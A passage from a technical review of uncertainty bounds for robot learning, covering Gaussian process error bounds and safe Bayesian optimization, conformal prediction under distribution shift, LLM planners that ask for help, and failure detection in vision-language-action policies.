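and holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every input x and after every measurement at once. Many implementations set β to 2, probably because a Gaussian variable falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. But that figure applies to one input at one moment, and only if f is a random draw from the model's prior. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give a multiplier for such random draws that covers all candidate inputs and all rounds. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.01, it is 6.5 by the hundredth round.

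The friction in a real joint is one particular function, not a random draw. For this case, Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound with very large constants, which Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, improved to

β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

- B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of how much the function varies.
- R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Given the earlier measurements, its mean must be zero, so a constant offset in the torque sensor breaks the assumption.
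- γ is the maximum information gain, the most that the given number of measurements could reveal about f. Each measurement contributes ½ log(1 + σ²/λ), where σ² is the variance at that input just before the measurement. With λ = 1, a measurement far from all others contributes 0.35, and repeating it contributes only 0.20.

The proof splits the error in two:

1. The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements. Even without noise it would differ from f(x), because it smooths the data and has none in some places. This part of the error is at most the norm of f times σ(x).
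2. The noise adds an error of at most σ(x) times a measure of the accumulated noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, that measure never exceeds the square-root term times R.

With B = 5, R = 0.1, γ = 20 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 7.16 and β is about 5.7, 5 of which comes from the norm bound B. If the true norm is 20, β should be about 20.7. A band with β = 5.7 or β = 2 might still contain the function, but no theorem guarantees it.

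A multiplier means little without the σ that goes with it. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem requires λ to be slightly above 1, even though the noise variance in this example is only 0.01. A later version allows the real noise variance and replaces γ with a quantity computed from the measurements:

β = B + (R/√λ) √(log det(I + K/λ) + 2 log(1/δ))

The table compares the multipliers after 100 measurements, taking the information gain as 20 in every row.

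| Multiplier | λ in the variance formula | β if the norm is 5 | β if the norm is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | about 2,165 | about 2,165 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | just above 1 | 5.7 | 20.7 |
| Later version | 0.01 | 12.0 | 27.0 |
| Common practice | varies | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 |

The later version gives a narrower band where data are plentiful, despite its larger β. At a speed the engineer has measured 100 times, σ is about 0.10 with λ = 1 and 0.01 with λ = 0.01, so the error limits are 0.57 and 0.12 respectively.

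### Why nobody knows the norm

If a function is a weighted sum of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is Σ Σ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is large if the function changes a lot within one length scale.

Friction does this when a joint reverses direction. Suppose the torque is +1 at one speed and −1 at another, and the kernel value between the two speeds is κ. Any function that passes through both points has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − κ)). With a length scale of 1 rad/s, measurements at +0.5 and −0.5 rad/s therefore show only that the norm is at least 2.3. The same measurements are consistent with a reversal that takes place entirely within 0.4 rad/s, which requires a norm of at least about 5, or within 0.1 rad/s, which requires at least 20. A perfectly abrupt reversal has no finite norm.

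More data can raise this lower limit but can't supply an upper one, because the function could always change sharply between two measured speeds. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that can be used to derive a numerical upper limit from realistic engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, repeats that this is currently impossible.

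The assumed norm matters most far from the data. If k(x, x) = 1, a norm of at most B implies that f(x) lies between −B and B everywhere. Far from all measurements, μ is about 0 and σ about 1, so the band with B = 5 extends to ±5.7, slightly wider than the ±5 that the engineer's assumption already implied. A robot can use the band to detect that it is in an unfamiliar region, but the error bound there comes entirely from the assumption.

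When the norm is known, the bound can be practical. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) generated 50 random functions, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and gave the method the correct kernel and norm. The multipliers averaged between 4.2 and 5.0 for failure probabilities from 10% down to 0.01%, and the band contained the whole function every time. They also simulated a mass on a spring with unknown friction. The bound computed from 100 measurements gave a controller much more room to move than the friction limits assumed beforehand did, and still guaranteed with probability 99.9% that the system would stay within the permitted range.

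### Choosing what to try on hardware

Safe Bayesian optimization uses the band to decide which experiments a robot may run. Suppose engineers want to tune a controller's gain on a physical arm, where a poor setting could make the arm unstable. Let f(x) be the arm's performance with setting x, and let h be the lowest acceptable performance. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, also needs a limit L on how fast performance can change between settings:

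1. Begin with at least one setting that is safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and compute the lower edge of the band, μ − βσ, at each safe setting.
3. Add every new setting that must also be safe. A setting qualifies if the lower edge at some safe setting, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least h.
4. Among the safe settings, consider those that could be the best and those that could help to enlarge the safe set. Try the one with the widest band.
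5. Record the result and return to step 2.

Suppose the model predicts a performance of 0.9 at a safe setting, with σ = 0.05, h = 0.5 and L = 0.1 per unit of gain.

| β | Lower edge of the band | New settings that count as safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | within 3 units |
| 5.7 | 0.61 | within about 1.1 units |
| 20.7 | −0.14 | none |

If β should have been 5.7, the true performance at this setting could be 0.7. Performance at a setting 3 units away could then be only 0.4, below the acceptable minimum, and the algorithm with β = 2 would still let the arm try it. With β = 20.7, the arm can't try anything new based on this result.

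Fiedler and colleagues measured both problems in simulation. In the published implementations they cite, the multiplier β is 2, 3 or 4, and they know of none that uses a value justified by theory. They first generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 data sets for each. With β = 2, the band missed part of the function for 27% of the data sets on average, and this rate varied widely between functions. The test was demanding because the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band.

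They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, for 20 trials per run, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The table's last column gives the final performance above the safety threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| Setting of SafeOpt | Runs that never began exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Same, worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
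| β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

When the assumed norm was too low, under 1% of runs were unsafe on average, so a test on many functions could have missed the problem. But the guarantee has to hold for the one function that describes the robot, and for the worst function it failed in more than one run in eight. Final performance was also better with the low norm than with the correct one, so good results on hardware don't show that the assumed norm is high enough.

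Even with the correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never began exploring. None of the million runs was unsafe, although the guarantee allows 1%, which also suggests that the band is wider than necessary. All the functions were synthetic and had one input, and the researchers knew their norm because they had set it. An engineer working with a physical robot wouldn't know the norm, and so couldn't tell which row of the table applied.

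Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt has been used successfully with a fixed β. Engineers can adjust β by trial and error when an occasional failed trial does no damage, but not when the first unsafe trial could destroy the robot, which is the situation SafeOpt is meant for.

### Learned kernels and smaller data sets

Engineers rarely know the length scale either, and usually choose the value that makes the measured data most probable. The theorems hold only if the kernel is chosen independently of the data and its function space contains the true function. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues called how to treat learned kernel parameters an important open question.

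A length scale that is too long makes σ too small. For example, σ at two units from a single measurement is 0.99 with a length scale of 1 but 0.48 with a length scale of 4. If an engineer measures friction only at moderate speeds, where it changes slowly, the fitted length scale will probably be too long near zero speed, where friction reverses direction.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this on 50 functions with a true length scale of 0.2, using a model with a length scale of 0.5. At a permitted failure rate of 10%, the band failed more often than permitted for 2 of the functions. At 0.01%, it did so for 13. With the two length scales swapped, the band contained the function in every run. They state that the theorem still holds without changes whenever the model's length scale is shorter than the true one. B may still have to be larger, because the same function can have a larger norm under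 a shorter length scale. For one input and these two length scales, the norm can increase by a factor of up to √(0.5/0.2), or about 1.6.

In the 2024 experiments on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function's rate can't be below the average, so at least one figure is wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

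A bound can allow for a wrong kernel if the engineer knows how far it is from the right one. The version Fiedler and colleagues derived contained every function in their test, but it was about 95 wide on average. For comparison, a function with a norm of 2, like the example they plot, always stays between −2 and 2.

Exact Gaussian process regression is also slow on large data sets. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the number of measurements, so 10,000 measurements need about 10¹² steps. The simplest remedy is to keep only some of the data. The theorem still applies to the smaller set, provided that the selection doesn't depend on the noise, but σ is larger. Other sparse approximations replace the full formulas with ones that need less computation, and the theorem covers them only if their errors have known limits and the bound includes those limits. For example, if an approximation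 can be wrong by up to 0.05 in the mean and 0.01 in σ, a band with β = 5.7 has to grow by 0.05 + 5.7 × 0.01, or about 0.11, on each side.

### Estimating the norm or avoiding it

One response is to estimate the norm from the robot's own data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this for safe Bayesian optimization, and estimates the norm locally so that the robot can explore more freely where the function is smooth. The method still assumes that the function belongs to the space defined by the kernel. Since measurements give only a lower limit on the norm, any such estimate must also assume that the function is no rougher between the measured points than it appears from the data.

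Recent theory has mostly relaxed other assumptions. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows more kinds of noise but still requires a known limit B, and cites two papers from 2025 that do the same. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026), which covers planning where to take measurements, gives a worst-case bound meant to hold even when the kernel's parameters are unknown. That bound also contains the norm of the function. Not knowing the norm matters little for choosing where to measure, because a smaller σ reduces the bound whatever the norm is. But keeping a robot's error below a fixed limit requires the bound's numerical value, which depends on the norm.

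*Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2025) uses the distances that the kernel defines between inputs to bound the expected highest and lowest values over unseen data, rather than multiplying the posterior variance. A bound on an expected value is weaker than one that holds for a particular robot with 99% probability, and it still depends on choosing a suitable kernel.

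A better method can at least make the bounds less sensitive to the choice of norm limit. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) uses convex optimization to find the highest and lowest possible values of f(x), given the data, a norm limit and a limit on the noise. In one test with a norm limit of 1,200, these values were 20 apart on average, compared with 1,090 for a Gaussian process bound. Doubling the norm limit increased the gaps to 24 and 2,158. An engineer could therefore choose a very cautious norm limit without making the bounds useless, but would need a firm limit on the noise and would still have to decide how large a norm limit is cautious enough.

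Fiedler and colleagues remove the norm from the safety check altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, keeps the Gaussian process only for choosing which safe setting to try next. It decides what is safe from the limit L on the slope and a limit E on the size of the noise. After a reading y at setting x, another setting x′ is safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

If E = 0.02, a reading of 0.9 in the controller example makes every setting within 3.8 units safe. The guarantee is certain rather than probable as long as L and E are correct, and it does not depend on β. In the same kind of simulation as before, LoSBO had no unsafe trials, failed to begin exploring in 0.018% of runs, and reached 90.9% of the best possible performance. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore well.

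A slope limit is a weaker assumption than a norm limit. With the squared exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B/ℓ, but a slope limit doesn't imply a norm limit. Engineers can also interpret a slope physically, and can sometimes derive a limit from a detailed simulation. But they can't safely estimate the limit by trying settings on the robot, because they would need to know which settings are safe before trying them. In the experiments, the researchers calculated the slope limit L from the true function and added 10%, so the results don't show what happens when L is too low. L could easily be too low in controller tuning, where performance may change slowly over most settings and then drop sharply once the arm becomes unstable.

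## Conformal prediction and what shift does to it

Error bounds for Gaussian processes need a known limit on how much the true function can vary. Conformal prediction needs no such limit and works with any model, including an overconfident network. It turns the model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It does require the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the cases the robot meets later. Data are exchangeable if changing their order doesn't change their joint distribution. This is true of all i.i.d. data, and also of parcels that a robot takes one by one from a well-mixed bin, which aren't independent because each draw changes what is left.

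### From held-out scores to a set of answers

Split conformal prediction, the most common version, keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them only for calibration. Suppose a model chooses among four ways to pick up a parcel (suction, pinch, scoop or both arms), only one of which works for each parcel. The procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* then has four steps:

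1. Run the model on n calibration parcels. Score each parcel as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose an error target α and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take as the threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 100 parcels and a target of 10%, this is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score.
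4. For a new parcel, output every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.8, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. For a parcel to which the model assigns 70% for suction, 25% for pinch, 4% for scoop and 1% for both arms, the set is {suction, pinch}.

The proof of the guarantee is short:

1. The set misses the correct answer only if that answer scores above the threshold.
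2. Put the new parcel's score together with the 100 calibration scores. Since the 101 parcels are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101 (ignoring ties).
3. The new score is at or below the 91st smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 91 or lower. The probability of this is 91/101, or 90.1%.

The proof doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. Suppose a network is wrong on 20 of the 100 calibration parcels and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% on each of those 20. The 91st smallest score is then 0.999, so the sets include every answer with a probability of at least 0.1%. The network is still overconfident, but the sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time.

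### What the guarantee leaves out

Like the certificate for the mug-grasping policy, the 90% is an average. If nine parcels in ten are cardboard and the rest are wrapped in film, the sets could always contain the correct answer for cardboard and never for film. Angelopoulos and Bates note that in general no method can guarantee 90% for every individual input.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. If the model outputs random noise, the set includes each of the four answers about 90% of the time, so it contains about 3.6 answers on average.

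Finally, the 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage (the share of new cases in which the prediction set contains the correct answer) varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for sets of 100 parcels and about 1 point for sets of 1,000.

### Robots that ask which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a large language model (LLM). Their system, KnowNo, was to their knowledge the first to do this for language-based planning. Take the instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The LLM proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers its own multiple-choice question, and its probability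 for each letter serves as its confidence in that option. (Scoring whole sentences works badly because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.)

Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of options. The robot executes the option if only one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several. As long as the person answers correctly, the plan is wrong only when the set misses the correct option. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 examples and tightened the threshold so that the guarantee holds with 99% probability for the calibration set they drew. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% success then requires calibrating for an error of about 11% instead of 15%.

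Tasks with several steps need more care, because the robot's actions affect what it sees next. An engineer could calibrate each step separately and divide the allowed error probability among the steps. If the total is 10% and there are 50 steps, each step gets 0.2%. By the union bound, which adds up these probabilities, the chance of at least one error is at most 10%. But with n calibration episodes, each step's threshold is the score in position 0.998(n + 1), rounded up, when the scores are in increasing order. With fewer than 499 episodes, that position exceeds the number of scores, so the threshold is infinite and the robot has to output every option at every step. With exactly 499, the threshold is the largest score, so one odd episode can make the sets very large.

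Ren and colleagues consider union bounds too conservative and calibrate on whole episodes instead. They score an episode by its worst step, the one where the LLM gave the correct option the lowest probability. If the correct option passes the threshold at that step, it passes at every step. A 10% error target then requires only nine calibration episodes for a finite threshold. However, the hardest steps determine the threshold, and it applies to the easy steps too.

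The calibration episodes contain only situations that follow correct actions. This is enough because the robot stays in such situations until its prediction set first omits the correct option. Foster and colleagues make a similar argument about behaviour cloning.

The table compares KnowNo with Simple Set on real robots. Simple Set adds options, most probable first, until their probabilities sum to a set level. Ren and colleagues chose that level so that both methods would plan equally well in simulation.

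| Task and target for KnowNo | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Help requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting toy food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | – |

KnowNo reached its target for correct plans in both tasks, but in the sorting task the robot had to ask for help at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee covers only the plan. In the kitchen, the robot planned correctly in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%, because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan.

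A worse model led to more requests for help instead of more wrong plans. Ren and colleagues replaced their LLM with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. In a test without hardware, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of trials with a request for help rose from 67% to 86%.

### Checking movements before executing them

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can execute any plan it chooses. In its method, a policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a network called a world model predicts the camera images that each would produce. A vision-language model describes these predicted outcomes in words, and a second one judges which description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an option.

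The conformal set then determines what the robot does. If the set contains one movement, the robot executes it. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over, and engineers use the person's corrections to retrain the policy.

Asking the model directly for probabilities gave overconfident answers. Conformal prediction can compensate for this only by enlarging the prediction sets, which makes the robot ask too many questions. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then rate the options under each one. In one example, a user asks for a block to be put in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten options the model proposes use the right-hand hole. If the model has listed left-handedness as a possibility,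 it also gives some probability to "none of the above".

They calibrated for 85% coverage on 80 pairs of a scene and an instruction. Half the pairs were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin" when there are two bins. In tests on three tasks, with 40 cases each, the sets reached this coverage with fewer questions than the alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step, for instance, often led to a question in nearly every case. The next table shows results for a real arm placing a cup, with 20 trials per column for each method.

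| Method | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions | Wrong movement executed, ambiguous instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy alone | 35% | 35% | – |
| Model's judgement, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% | 10% |
| Same, after retraining | 90% | 80% | 20% |

Calibration reduced wrong movements under ambiguous instructions from 8 to 2 in 20 trials. This is the most relevant result for overconfidence, though the sample is small. After retraining, the number of wrong movements rose to 4, but the robot also completed more tasks. A person controlled the arm about 6% of the time, compared with 16% for a method that triggers a request for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees.

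In simulation, success after retraining was only 70% with clear instructions and 65% with ambiguous ones. If justified requests for help count as correct decisions, these figures rise to 90% and 75%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the world model's difficulty with precise contact. Their guarantee assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions of those predictions are correct.

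The test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and for the cup task even the instructions came from the same list. The experiment therefore supports the method where exchangeability holds, but doesn't test it under shift.

### When deployment differs from calibration

If the total variation distance between the calibration and warehouse distributions is 0.3, the probability of any event differs between them by at most 30 percentage points. A prediction set guaranteed to contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time in calibration is therefore guaranteed to contain it at least 60% of the time in the warehouse.

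Coverage can fall that far. In the example with two kinds of parcel, the sets always contained the correct answer for cardboard and never for film. If the share of film rises from 10% to 40%, the distance is 0.3 and coverage is exactly 60%. The size of the sets does not reflect this drop, because the threshold was fixed in the laboratory.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that also applies if every calibration case comes from a different distribution. If the data are independent and d_i is the distance between calibration case i and the new case, coverage falls by at most the average of 2d_i − d_i². If every distance is 0.3, coverage can fall by up to 51 percentage points, from 90% to 39%. The direct argument gives a higher floor because it relies on all the calibration cases sharing one distribution. *Learning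 Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a formula of the same form for a robot that learns from a person which states are unsafe.

Either bound can be far too pessimistic, because a shift affects coverage only if it changes the scores. New lighting might leave them unchanged, and a move to easier parcels can raise coverage above 90%. But the engineer can't tell whether coverage will fall, rise or stay the same without labelled cases from the warehouse.

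Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of standard conformal prediction on Australian electricity-use data fell far below its 90% target for a substantial period.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

If engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can weight each calibration case by a density ratio, which is the probability of its inputs in the new conditions divided by their probability in the old ones. Barber and colleagues credit this method to Tibshirani and co-authors (2019). It assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs become more or less common but the same input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. It therefore can't correct for a worn gripper, which changes those outcomes.

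Suppose the 100 calibration parcels include 90 of cardboard and 10 with film, and every film parcel scores higher than every cardboard one. The ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest film score, so the sets miss the correct answer for most new film parcels. If 40% of warehouse parcels have film, each film parcel in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each cardboard one gets 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The threshold rises to the 98th smallest score for a new cardboard parcel and the 99th for a new film parcel, which restores 90% coverage.

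Reweighting makes the threshold less precise, because the 100 weighted cases provide about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones. It also fails if the laboratory had no film, because the ratio is then infinite. With camera images, the engineer would have to estimate the ratio over thousands of pixel values. Wrong weights remove the guarantee even if nothing has shifted.

Barber and colleagues avoid density ratios by fixing the weights in advance, for instance by giving recent cases more weight. The loss of coverage is then at most the weighted average of 2d_i − d_i². If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage.

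Suppose conditions drift steadily, so that a case k steps old is a distance of 0.001k from the new one. The table assumes 1,000 independent calibration cases and a 10% error target.

| Weight of each case relative to the next newer one | Sum of the weights | Guaranteed coverage | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 23% | finite |
| 0.99 | 99 | 72% | finite |
| 0.95 | 19 | 86% | finite |
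| 0.85 | 5.7 | at least 89% | infinite |

Giving old cases less weight improves the guarantee, but when too little weight remains, the threshold becomes infinite and the sets contain every answer. The engineer has to choose the weights without knowing how fast conditions are drifting. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also recommends giving recent data more weight. But reweighting doesn't help on the day a robot moves to a new building, because all its calibration cases come from the old one.

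### When the robot's own policy changes

An update to the robot's policy also breaks exchangeability, because the new policy leads to different situations. If the environment responds to actions as before, its part of the density ratio cancels. To get the weight of a recorded episode, we then divide the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's and multiply these ratios over all steps. But if the new policy is 10% more likely to take each action in a 50-step episode, that episode gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, so a few episodes can largely determine the threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high dimensions has limited the use of conformal prediction under shift.

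Another approach is to widen the safety margin by the most that the update could change the scores. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does this for robots that move among people or vehicles they can't control:

new margin = old margin + β × largest change in the policy

β limits how strongly other agents react to a change in the robot's behaviour. Suppose a robot keeps 0.5 metres from a pedestrian's predicted position, an update changes its speed by at most 0.1 metres per second, and β is 2 seconds. The new margin is 0.7 metres. But β is an assumption, and if the correct value is 5 seconds, the margin should be 1 metre. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a threshold from one policy to the next with a similar offset that also depends on an assumed limit.

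The margin can also cause a shift. If a robot keeps farther away from pedestrians, they may walk differently, and the margin that engineers calculated from the pedestrians' earlier behaviour may no longer be right. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin that remains right after pedestrians react to it. In an invented example, pedestrians react to a margin of *m* metres in a way that makes a margin of 0.4 + 0.5*m* metres necessary. Repeated recalibration from zero gives margins of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 metres, and settles at 0.8. If stronger reactions made 0.4 + 1.2*m* metres necessary, repeated recalibration would increase the margin without limit.

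*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and calculates an error bound for each. It corrects for shift within a region by assuming a limit on how fast the prediction error can change between nearby states. Smaller regions need a smaller correction, but each needs its own calibration data.

Like the Gaussian process bounds, all of these margins depend on a limit that someone has to know in advance. Yuan and colleagues instead recalibrate after retraining their policy. This avoids assuming a limit, but requires new labelled data after each update.

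### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive methods make no assumption about the shift and instead react to errors. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed comparing the coverage so far with the target and adjusting the error level for the next prediction. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a related rule that changes the threshold q directly:

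q at the next step = q + η × (error − α)

The error is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, each miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and each success lowers it by 0.01. If the scores lie between 0 and B, the share of misses in any window of W steps is at most

α + (B + η) / (ηW)

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses, because a long run of misses would push the threshold above every possible score. With B = 1, the limit is 11% over 1,000 steps and 21% over 100 steps. Over ten steps, it is 120%, so all ten predictions could be wrong without exceeding it.

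The guarantee therefore controls the long-run error rate but doesn't prevent the first error. If the threshold starts at 0.5 and a sudden change raises every score to 1, the robot makes six errors in a row before the threshold exceeds 1. A walking robot may only stumble after six bad forecasts of the terrain, but one bad forecast of a pedestrian's path can be fatal.

A low long-run error rate doesn't make the sets informative either. A method that outputs every possible answer nine times out of ten and no answer the tenth time has an error rate of exactly 10%.

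The robot must also find out soon afterwards whether each prediction was right. Huang and colleagues point out that a legged robot gets this feedback when it walks over the terrain it predicted. But a robot that confidently puts the wrong bowl in the microwave gets no feedback unless someone notices the mistake.

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated motorway with 50 other cars. A network predicted how close the nearest car would come, and they added the threshold to this prediction as a safety margin. When the total exceeded a limit, the car switched from a fast policy to a cautious one. The theory assumes that cautious driving makes the predictions more reliable, and the switch improves safety only if this is true. They also trained a policy that received the threshold as an input and had to learn how to use it. Each run ended after 40 seconds or at the first collision.

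| Permitted speed | Fast policy | Learned use of the threshold | Switching rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20–30 m/s, as in training | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 32.2 s at 29.4 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 25.0 s at 32.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 20.1 s at 34.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

The switching rule greatly lengthened the runs under shift, mostly by making the vehicle drive more slowly. In the test with speeds of up to 40 m/s, it also allowed faster driving than dropout or an ensemble at the same collision rate. The learned policy did much worse than the switching rule, so having a good measure of uncertainty didn't ensure that the policy learned to use it. Even with the switching rule, runs at the widest speed range lasted 34.9 seconds on average, so some ended in a collision before the threshold had risen far enough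 to prevent it.

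## How well current robot policies detect their own failures

Conformal prediction can set a threshold on any score, but the threshold helps only if the score differs between successful and failed runs. Many current VLA policies output no such score, so researchers have built scores from the policies' actions, weights and internal features. They test these scores mostly in simulation, on the LIBERO manipulation tasks, because a meaningful comparison takes hundreds of successes and failures.

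### Success under controlled shifts

Success on the standard LIBERO test is weak evidence that a policy will succeed in new conditions, because the test tasks are the training tasks with slightly different object positions (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *LIBERO-PRO*). Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven conditions one at a time and measured how often ten policies still succeeded. The table shows the results for four of those policies.

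| Condition changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | UniVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.8% | 50.3% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 70.3% | 34.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 71.8% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 73.0% | 59.1% |
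| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 67.7% | 80.0% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.8% | 25.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist. A version without it succeeded only 16.8% of the time after a change of viewpoint.

Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less than most other changes did, apparently because the instruction had little influence on what the robot did. When Fei and colleagues deleted it, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot still tended to fetch the original object.

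Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with random letters in one test and removed the target object in another. The arm made nearly the same movements each time, closing its gripper on empty air when the object was missing. For OpenVLA and π0, the success rate fell to zero once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place. π0.5, a newer policy trained on more diverse data, still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

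Neither benchmark paper measures how the policies' confidence changes with their success. But if the movements are nearly the same with and without the object, any score computed only from those movements must be nearly the same too.

### Why the spread of sampled actions is not confidence

Policies such as π0 and π0.5 generate continuous actions by flow matching. They start from random noise and move it in small steps towards a chunk of actions, following a learned velocity field, so different starting noise leads to different actions. They don't output a probability that the actions will succeed. An engineer could in principle calculate the actions' probability density, but this takes a lot of computation, and the density measures how typical the actions are of the demonstrations, not whether they will work.

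A natural substitute is to sample several action chunks and measure how much they vary. Lee and Har (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* that this mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, which here reflects the variety of the demonstrations. Epistemic uncertainty shows up as disagreement between models, which sampling from a single policy can't reveal.

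For example (with invented figures), suppose people demonstrated reaching around a mug, half of them passing 10 cm to its left and half 10 cm to its right. The policy's sampled paths have a standard deviation of 10 cm, though all of them work. Now suppose someone moves a bowl 15 cm from where it was in the demonstrations. The policy still reaches for the old place, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, and misses every time. A robot that treated spread as uncertainty would call a person for help with the mug but not with the bowl.

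Something like the bowl case occurred when Lee and Har tested π0.5 on a group of LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. The policy succeeded in 21% of runs, and the spread of its sampled actions separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.484, no better than chance. But the AUROC averaged 0.814 over all 12 groups of shifted tasks, so the spread is useful overall for detecting failures.

A policy may produce more varied actions where it has to extrapolate. Keller and colleagues found this in SmolVLA, a small flow-matching policy, on tasks for which it had no demonstrations. The entropy of the sampled actions then had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the lack of demonstrations, but this fell to 0.21 once the policy had received some demonstrations of every task.

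### Action probabilities in token-based policies

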